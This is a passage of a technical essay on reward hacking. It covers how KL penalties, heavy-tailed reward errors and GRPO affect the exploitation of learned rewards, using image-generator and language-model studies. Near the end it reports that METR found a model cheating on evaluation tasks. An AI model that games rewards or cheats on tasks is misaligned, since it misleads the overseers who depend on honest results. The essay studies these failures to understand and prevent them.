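Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the generator unchanged, so each new search starts again from ordinary samples. Training a policy also begins with ordinary samples, but every update changes the weights, and the next samples come from the changed model. For a language model, the update usually has the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

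Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes reply $y$ to a given prompt, $r(y)$ is the reply's reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. The rule makes replies with rewards above the baseline more probable and the rest less probable. It uses only the rewards of replies that the policy has written, not the gradient of the reward with respect to the text, which is the kind of gradient that leads a pixel search to static.

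### What sampling can find

A reply that the policy never samples receives no direct reinforcement, however high its reward would be. If one kind of bad reply has a probability of $10^{-12}$, a run that samples 10 million replies has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing at least one.

The policy also uses the same weights for many prompts. A search through latents can tailor its result to a single image, but an exploit that gains 30 units of reward on one prompt in 10,000 raises the policy's average reward by only 0.003. A gain of 0.1 on every prompt raises the average over thirty times as much. Training therefore favours exploits that work on almost every prompt, although a large enough model can still learn different exploits for different prompts.

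These obstacles slow the discovery of adversarial optima but do not prevent it, because training can reach them in stages. Suppose a bad reply combines four features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing once the previous ones are in place. The full combination has a probability of $10^{-12}$. But if each feature raises the reward by itself, training can find the first in about 1,000 samples, make it common, and then find the next. Because all replies depend on the same weights, training can also change the probability of replies that were never sampled. For example, rewarding slightly longer answers may make much longer ones more probable before the policy has produced any.

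Most evidence on how tightly sampling limits training comes from tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models already produce the correct answers before reinforcement learning if they get 128 or 1,024 attempts. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues usually allowed thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, yet with 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle.

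When every sampled answer to a question fails, all the rewards equal the baseline and the update is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this, in which a teacher gives guidance on a few such questions so that some samples succeed and training can reinforce them. Training against a reward model may not require a teacher, because the model gives each reply its own score and can reward partial progress. Such training can probably move the policy further from its starting point than the results with right-or-wrong rewards suggest, toward both good replies and exploits.

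### A generator that can change

In latent search, the generator's fixed weights filtered the classifier's gradient. Weight training can undo that filter. Take the score $u + 10v$ again, where $v$ measures movement off the data manifold, and let the generator produce

$$u = m_u + z_1, \qquad v = m_v + \delta z_2.$$

Training can adjust $m_u$ and $m_v$, which both start at zero. The average score is $m_u + 10m_v$, so the gradient on these two weights is $(1, 10)$ for any leak $\delta$, the same as in pixel search. With $\delta = 0.01$, training that follows this gradient gets 99 percent of its gain from $v$, compared with 1 percent for a search through latents.

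Learning from samples delays the problem. With the same leak, $v$ hardly varies between samples, so single-sample estimates of the slope for $m_v$ have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 100. The signal matches the noise after about 100 samples, compared with two for $m_u$. At $\delta = 0.0001$ this takes about a million samples, and at $\delta = 0$ the samples contain no information about $v$.

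### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. For a fixed prompt, training then maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the second sum is the KL divergence, measured in nats. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in a few lines, adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

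$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the old one with each reply's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Classifier guidance aims at a target of the same form, with $1/\beta$ as the guidance scale.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. They treat this collapse as a separate problem from a bad reward, because even a perfect reward would produce a model that gives the same reply every time. The Bayesian reading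 explains why the penalty preserves variety, but the evidence can still be unreliable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have adversarial examples that a policy can exploit.

The penalty also restores the filter from latent search. In the two-direction example, optimizing with the penalty moves the average of $u$ by $1/\beta$ and the average of $v$ by $10\delta^2/\beta$. The output therefore moves $10\delta^2$ along $v$ for each unit along $u$, the same ratio as with a fixed generator.

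Real training can depart from the formula in several ways. For example, the formula assumes that the policy controls the whole output, which is true of a written reply but not of a transcript that includes results from outside tools. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case where the policy has only one available action, and a fair coin flip then sets the reward to 1 or 0. At $\beta = 1$ the formula would raise the chance of success from 50 to 73 percent, but no policy can change the odds of the coin flip.

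The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small, this limitation pushes training toward a policy that repeats a few valid outputs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers leave out the KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often gives about the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence.

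### When rare bad outputs win

Suppose bad outputs have a total probability of $10^{-12}$ under the pretrained model and a reward 30 units higher than all other outputs. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by $e^{30}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{13}$, which makes them about 11 times as likely as all other outputs combined. At $\beta = 2$, the factor is only $e^{15}$, and their odds are about 3 in a million.

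In general, bad outputs with a small prior probability $p$ and an excess reward $\Delta$ dominate the optimum when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} > \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

For $p = 10^{-12}$ the right-hand side is 27.6, so the odds are even at $\beta = 1.09$. They fall sharply as $\beta$ increases, to about 7 in 100 at $\beta = 1.2$.

In the usual formula for reward models, an excess of 30 means odds of ten trillion to one that a person would prefer the bad output, which no collection of ratings could support. But the required excess is smaller when $\beta$ is smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$, an excess of 2.8 is enough, which corresponds to an unremarkable 94 percent preference.

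The condition describes the optimum, which a training run may never reach. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy would produce bad outputs 91 percent of the time, but a run of 10 million samples would probably not contain a single bad output. Training could therefore settle on harmless replies unless something led the policy to the bad outputs in stages.

### How improbable bad behaviour really is

A long stretch of strange behaviour can be more probable under $p$ than it looks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealized pretrained model that predicts the actions of trusted people by Bayesian inference over all computer programs. In a situation unlike any in its training data, the data cannot rule out that the people would switch to some simple new behaviour, so the model gives that behaviour a meaningful probability even if they would never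 do it. The paper proves that, after an unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the model stays below a bound set by the length of a few short program descriptions. This bound grows extremely slowly with more training data.

They looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, a large language model. The policy played a teacher, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The policy was allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation, and it used much of that at the start to switch to silence. Staying silent then added almost no divergence, because after several empty turns the original model gives another empty turn a high probability. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations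 89 percent of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, the policy fell silent less consistently. A behaviour that uses all 10 nats has a prior probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that the teacher keeps saying nothing in even that share of real conversations, so the pretrained model had apparently overestimated how often people behave this way. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. It does show why a small penalty per word gives little reassurance about a long conversation.

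### Heavy-tailed errors

With a fixed excess of 30, a large enough $\beta$ always suppresses the bad outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that increasing $\beta$ can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high rewards falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. In that case, for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

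The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of getting a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. These outputs then contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. If their original probability was $\bar F(t)$, the KL cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

The table gives the cost for $c = 10$ with a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, and with a light tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

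| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same average reward with almost no KL penalty by producing rarer, more extreme outputs. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the formula for the optimum does not apply.

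Kwa and colleagues wrote the reward as $V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. If $V$ is light-tailed, its average approaches that of the pretrained model as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the reward grows without limit. This holds however $V$ and $X$ are related.

They also proved that if the value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the average value without limit. The reason is easiest to see when $Z$ is finite, since $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$ and the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. If $V$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, its average rises by $1/\beta$.

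Independence is a strong assumption. The worked example violated it because the bad outputs had the largest error, although their limited excess reward kept the tail light. Kwa and colleagues thought that real reward models probably violate independence too, and suggested that this is why quality falls in measured training runs. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, the very highest rewards go mostly to mediocre outputs when the errors are large for those outputs and absent for excellent ones.

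Kwa and colleagues then tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot-written texts rewards that roughly followed a bell curve. Its rewards for random strings were harder to interpret. A sample of that size provides little information about outputs with a probability of $10^{-12}$, so they also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 1.9 units above normal text, and its log-probability under the chatbot was about $-1{,}340$. By the condition above, that string would dominate only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014. A stronger search might find something worse, and many different strings could together have a larger prior probability.

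A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its highest reward is finite and the theorem can hold only approximately. For these two reward models, errors that depend on quality are therefore a more immediate concern than heavy tails.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier artificially. They recommend replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more severely. One version is

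$$D_2 = \log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the pretrained policy produces bad outputs with probability $10^{-12}$, a KL limit of 10 nats lets an optimized policy produce them up to 39 percent of the time, while the same limit on $D_2$ allows at most 0.015 percent. Zhang and colleagues proved that this kind of limit keeps the reward from growing without bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed reward distributions. The guarantee applies to the measured reward, not the true value, and the limit would restrict equally rare excellent outputs just as much.

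### Quality and typicality

That side effect is the basis of an objection to the whole approach. One participant in the 2022 dispute over generated faces argued that staying close to a pretrained model works by trading quality for typicality. Faces lose little quality this way because they are common in photographs. The participant predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those with faces would be very hard or impossible to steer toward good faces with a classifier. Like Erdil, the participant thought the same restriction would limit an AI's plans, and added that the best futures may look strange to people today.

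The formula for the optimum supports part of this. It treats an excellent output with a prior probability of $10^{-12}$ and a deserved excess reward of 30 the same as the bad outputs, so raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 suppresses it too. *ODIN* (2024) reports this trade-off in practice, where a stronger KL penalty stopped replies from growing too long but lowered their score against competing replies. Cohen and colleagues conceded that a penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit superhuman performance.

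A score alone is not enough to produce good work. A network that recognizes good essays lacks most of what it takes to write one, so a writer needs both a model of essays and a way to favour the good ones. More regularization can also improve results. In the worked example, the stronger penalty removes nearly all the bad outputs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a more general reason to restrict the available policies. If every policy is available, then except in trivial cases some change will raise the measured reward while lowering the true one.

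Defenders of learned planning also replied that the prior need not stay fixed, because a model can keep training on its own outputs and so learn to do new things. This does extend its reach, but it weakens the protection as well. If training reaches the optimum at $\beta = 2$, takes the result as the new $\pi_0$ and repeats the process with the same reward, the final policy is

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/2}\, e^{r(y)/2} = \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)},$$

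up to normalization, which is the optimum at $\beta = 1$. Two rounds take the bad outputs from 3 in a million to 11 to 1. The reply therefore works only if the reward improves between rounds, which is what its defenders had in mind when they proposed retraining the scoring network too.

A better reward could also reduce the need for the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar replies. On the data tested, policies trained on it without a KL penalty were still good despite a large KL divergence from the pretrained model, whereas the original reward model led to reward hacking under the same conditions. A stronger search might still find replies that the pessimistic model overrates.

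## What happens when generators are trained against learned rewards

The KL formula describes the end point of training, but a real run may stop well short of it or go wrong on the way. Image generators show most directly what happens in practice. As in pixel search, a network scores the output picture, but training changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels.

### Training on scores alone

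In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, against three rewards. The first, HPS, predicts which images people prefer. The second uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, and depends on whether the objects named in the prompt appear in the image. The third, ORM, is a language model that also accepts images, fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

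All four runs used reinforcement learning, so each update depended on the scores of finished images rather than on the gradient of the score. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 for HPS because its results on their metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

Training on each reward improved what that reward measured and made other things worse. Training on HPS gave vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or ORM gave simple scenes with one central object, which scored lower on human preference and image quality. All four runs also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Most of each image is plausible and the error is in one part of it, unlike the static that pixel search produces.

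To find out why the rewards allowed such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of errors and the other as flawed. The table shows how often each reward model scored the error-free image higher, counting ties as half.

| Reward model | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
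| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS performed at about chance, and the Aesthetic Score was higher for the flawed image in most pairs. The detector and ORM usually scored both images the same. When their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time, so they were mostly insensitive to the errors rather than biased toward them. An insensitive reward is still harmful because training then doesn't penalize an error as it spreads.

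The last row shows the remedy that Hong and colleagues proposed, a reward called ArtifactReward. They ask an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question until the answers best separated flawed from clean images in a set of about 200 examples. They then added this score to the original rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the results.

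| Training reward | Small model: alone | Small model: with ArtifactReward | Large model: alone | Large model: with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. For the 1-billion-parameter model, every original reward also raised it, despite the visible errors. Only the 7-billion-parameter model became less realistic than before training, and only with HPS or the detector alone. This may be because a weak generator can improve more from an imperfect score, so the gains outweigh the errors for longer.

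The improvement should also be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o is a vision-language model, like the one behind ArtifactReward, and the two may overlook the same errors. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a longer training run could exploit it too.

### A score that kept rising

Much recent work on image generators uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. Training then compares the reward $R_i$ of each image with the rest of its group:

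$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, replaces $r(y) - b$ in the policy update described earlier.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX this way with groups of eight images. When the reward was HPSv2, a version of HPS, the score rose throughout the run, but around step 160 the images collapsed into severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style while the score rose.

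Wang and colleagues blamed the division by the standard deviation. If four images have rewards of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, their advantages are $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$, the same as for rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A difference too small to mean anything therefore moves the weights as much as a large one. Scores on HPSv2 varied less within each group than scores on UnifiedReward, which fits the earlier collapse.

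Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the score with a win rate. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Images from the model trained this way kept FLUX's original style. Wang and colleagues attributed the improvement partly to the wider spread of the win rates, but the spread alone cannot explain it, because the method still divides rewards by their standard deviation. For the four images above, win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 give the same advantages as the original scores.

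Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. If the best of the four images had scored 0.300 instead of 0.283, its advantage would have been 1.73 with scores but still 1.34 with win rates. An image that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model would often be such an outlier. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from that of the new judge by keeping UnifiedReward as the reward model and turning its scores into win rates. The images darkened much less, but the result on their benchmark of how well images follow prompts rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method reached 69.5, so most of its gain came from the new judge.

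The problem is also hard to detect with other reward models. Training on HPSv2 lowered FLUX's benchmark result from 61.3 to 58.8, and the sample images were oversaturated. Yet the trained model scored slightly higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, none of which was used as a reward in its training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) proposed such agreement between reward models as a measure of over-optimization. Disagreement is good evidence of over-optimization, but agreement is weaker evidence that none has occurred, for the same reason that a second face classifier accepted failed reconstructions.

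### Retraining the reward with the generator

In the 2022 dispute, a defender of Grace's analogy called it a strawman to assume that the scoring network stays frozen while the generator improves. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a scoring network that is updated during training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, using images from another generator, Qwen-Image, as references. Whenever the trained model's images scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's vision network to tell the two sets apart. The reward model thus acted as the discriminator of a GAN, but the generator learned only from its scores.

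The main comparison holds the reward almost constant. Ordinary training with Flow-GRPO and a frozen PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, while the retrained version reached 22.78. Twelve expert raters judged the retrained version's images to be of higher quality in 70 percent of comparisons. Two generators can therefore have nearly the same score on a learned reward and differ clearly in quality, so the score does not measure how much hacking has taken place.

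Retraining PickScore did not remove its bias. People preferred the look of the new images to that of the original Stable Diffusion 3's images in 72.6 percent of cases, but image quality still tended to suffer. Mao and colleagues therefore tried replacing PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose vision network, adding a small layer that they kept training to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The resulting images' PickScore barely rose, to 21.90. But in 93.5 percent of comparisons, raters judged these images to be of higher quality than those from the generator trained on the frozen PickScore.

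The results of these experiments depend heavily on the reference images. The discriminator rewards the generator for producing images that resemble them, so the method needs examples at least as good as the desired result. Such examples are easy to find for faces or attractive pictures. They would be much harder to collect for plans better than any that people have made, which was Erdil's concern in the same dispute.

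Mao and colleagues also trained a model to write legible text in its images, using text-recognition accuracy as the reward. People preferred the look of their model's images to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3 percent of comparisons, and both methods had an accuracy of 0.91. This result is not evidence about the effect of retraining, because the text-recognition reward stayed fixed and the method only added a reward for similarity to the reference images.

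### Two directions of KL penalty

One can also limit how far the generator moves, leaving the reward unchanged. In Mao and colleagues' test, adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO cut the gain in PickScore from 1.12 to 0.14, and the images looked worse than those from their own method. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a newer version of the same generator gained 1.07 without the penalty and 0.97 with it. Mao and colleagues noted that a large penalty coefficient restricts learning and a small one fails to prevent hacking, so the two results may simply come from different settings.

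*iADD* (2026) compares methods at a fixed reward and at a fixed level of diversity. In this comparison, the KL penalty also reduced exploitation of the reward, but the penalized version did not perform as well as the paper's own method, which uses no penalty. Because a KL penalty limits deserved reward gains as much as mistaken ones, *GARDO* (2025) mainly penalizes images whose reward seems uncertain. This works only if the reward also seems uncertain when it is wrong.

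The usual penalty, the one in the earlier KL formula, is the reverse divergence, which averages over what the policy produces. The forward divergence averages over real data instead:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y) \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The reverse divergence is large when the policy often produces something the original model almost never did. The forward divergence is large when the policy has stopped producing something common in the data. Minimizing the forward divergence is equivalent to maximizing the probability of real examples, as pretraining does, so adding it as a penalty is like continuing to pretrain while training on the reward.

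The difference matters for rare bad outputs. Suppose again that these outputs have a prior probability of $10^{-12}$, and that the original model matches the data. If the policy produces them half the time and otherwise behaves as before, the reverse divergence is 13.1 nats. The forward divergence is only 0.69 nats, and would be about the same however rare the outputs were.

The optimum under the forward penalty is correspondingly worse. If $q$ is the total probability of the bad outputs and $\Delta$ their excess reward, the policy maximizes approximately

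$$\Delta q + \beta \log(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 1 - \beta/\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is larger than $\beta$. With an excess reward of 30 and $\beta = 2$, bad outputs make up 93 percent of the total, compared with 3 in a million under the reverse penalty. To suppress them, $\beta$ would have to be about 30 instead of just over 1. In theory, then, a forward penalty preserves variety but gives almost no protection against an exploit merely because the exploit is rare.

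Practical experience has been more favourable. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes DDRL, a method that applies the forward penalty to real training data. According to the survey, its developers tested it in over a million GPU hours of computation and with 10,000 human evaluations, and found that it helped prevent reward hacking. One possible reason is that training rarely gets near the theoretical optimum. An exploit still has to appear in the samples, and a network that must keep modelling real images well may be unable to generate bad ones at the same time, because it uses the same weights for both.

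Other comparisons also favour forward KL, but on different problems. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) reports better results with forward KL on simulated robot and movement tasks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the same for language models, but its reference distribution was a modified copy of the current policy, and the aim was to keep the policy from discarding unusual words too early. Neither result shows which direction of KL better prevents a policy from exploiting a learned reward.

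### Whether reward gradients make hacking worse

In all these experiments with GRPO, training used only the score of each finished image. If the reward is a neural network, one can also calculate how the score would change with every pixel and pass that gradient back through the generator to its weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(G_\theta(z)) = J_\theta^\top\, \nabla_x r.$$

Here $J_\theta$ gives how each pixel changes with each weight, and $\nabla_x r$ is the same kind of gradient that pixel search follows. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two well-known versions for diffusion models. ReFL passes the gradient back through a single denoising step, while DRaFT passes it back through the last several.

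Using the reward's gradient makes training faster. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, argues that reinforcement learning discards useful information when this gradient is available. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards sooner than reinforcement learning methods. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) implemented both kinds of method in one codebase for image generators that need only a few denoising steps. They found that gradient-based training was the most effective wherever the reward was differentiable and computing the gradient was practical.

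The same information might also make training reach adversarial optima sooner. According to Hong and colleagues, *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) suggested this and offered reinforcement learning as the more robust alternative. The two-direction example supports this, because training on scores needed many samples to detect the steep off-manifold slope, while backpropagation calculates it from a single image.

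Some results fit this prediction. *VARD* (2025) reports that backpropagating the reward without a KL penalty made a generator stop following prompts and produce texture-like noise. This is the closest trained generators have come to the static produced by pixel search. Noisy gradients can also make this kind of training unstable (*Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*), so some collapses may not be adversarial optima. But in VARD's comparison, image quality tended to fall as the reward rose, which suggests exploitation more than instability.

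Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, explicitly treated the problem as an adversarial attack. They used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured the sharpness of the reward, meaning how far it falls after a small worst-case change to the image. As sharpness rose, two other preference scores fell, PickScore (correlation $-0.80$) and ImageReward ($-0.67$). However, sharpness and these scores may all change steadily during training, so the correlations do not show that one causes the other.

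Their remedy replaces the reward with its lowest value nearby, which they approximate with one step down the gradient:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert}\right).$$

They also applied a similar change to the generator's weights. With the original reward, HPS v2.1 rose while other scores and visible image quality declined, whereas all the scores improved with the flattened reward. The method does not require retraining the reward model, which is a practical advantage over adversarial training.

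Training against the lowest reward within a distance $\rho$ should help mainly against narrow peaks. If the reward is $u + 10v$ everywhere, that lowest value is $u + 10v - \rho\sqrt{101}$. This differs from the original reward only by a constant, so the gradient is still $(1, 10)$ and training would move off the manifold as fast as before. A steady preference for saturated colours would probably survive for the same reason.

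Training on a reward's gradient doesn't always degrade the generator, though. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trained a video generator with several differentiable rewards and found that its own reward kept performance above the starting level throughout. The paper's likely explanation is that fine-tuning a general model to predict a single score weakens the model's understanding of video and makes it rely on superficial cues. Wang and colleagues got oversaturated images at step 160 even though they trained on scores alone, without the reward's gradient. Avoiding the gradient therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and a better reward may matter more than the choice of training method.

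The number of steps before a collapse is hard to compare across the studies because they used different generators, rewards and learning rates. A fair test would train one generator both ways on the same reward, stop both runs at the same score or the same KL divergence, and ask people to compare the images. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Mao and colleagues' experiment shows that the design is practical, but both of its methods used only scores.

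### Over-optimization in language policies

A language policy also normally learns from scores alone, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human raters with a large reward model, called the gold model, because asking people to rate every output during training would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

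The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued, even though the score from the smaller model kept improving. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately to each method and reward model, and $\beta$ is no longer the penalty strength. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks. A KL penalty raised the policy's score on the smaller model at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold score.

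Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to get the same improvement, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. The missing comparison between gradient-based and score-based image training would therefore be more informative if it matched the two runs by reward and asked people to judge the results than if it matched them by KL alone.

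One limitation is that the gold model was itself a network. The smaller models learned from its labels and were compared only with it, so the experiments could not detect where the gold model departed from human judgment. Measured against human judgment, over-optimization may start earlier than the curves show.

Newer training methods carry similar risks. GRPO was first developed for language models, so its division by the standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues criticized, works the same way for text.

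It is unclear how language policies compare with a direct search for high-scoring text. Kwa and colleagues' search found a string with a reward only slightly above that of normal text and a minuscule probability under the chatbot. A policy trained on the same reward model might never produce that string, but it might find fluent replies with more inflated rewards. Testing this would require running both methods against one reward model and having people assess the results, and no such comparison seems to be available.

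### Degenerate outputs and fluent exploits

Some of these failures are degenerate, meaning that the output has lost most of its normal content or structure. Examples are texture-like noise and the oversaturated images at step 160. The nearest equivalent in text is the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which shows that degenerate outputs are not always improbable under the pretrained model.

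Degenerate outputs are at least easy to notice. A developer who looks at a few samples will see that something is wrong, even if the score is at its highest, and can stop the run or return to an earlier version of the model.

Other failures still look natural. An image may show one large, tidy object because a detector finds it easily, but leave out most of the scene in the prompt. The distorted limbs that Hong and colleagues describe fall between the two kinds, since they are obvious on inspection but affect only part of an otherwise normal picture. Looking at samples is not enough to catch natural-looking failures, so someone has to check the output against the task.

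The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on that check. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2026 that the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 40 percent if it counts as failure and 57 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts. The estimated time horizon would be longer than these tasks if cheating counts as success or is discarded, and shorter if it counts as failure.

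Cheating on a long task requires coherent actions that suit the situation, so it has little in common with static or silence. A penalty for incoherent text would not remove it, and a grader that checks only the final result may count it as a success. METR's finding is about a finished model, so it does not show which rewards, if any, led the model to cheat.
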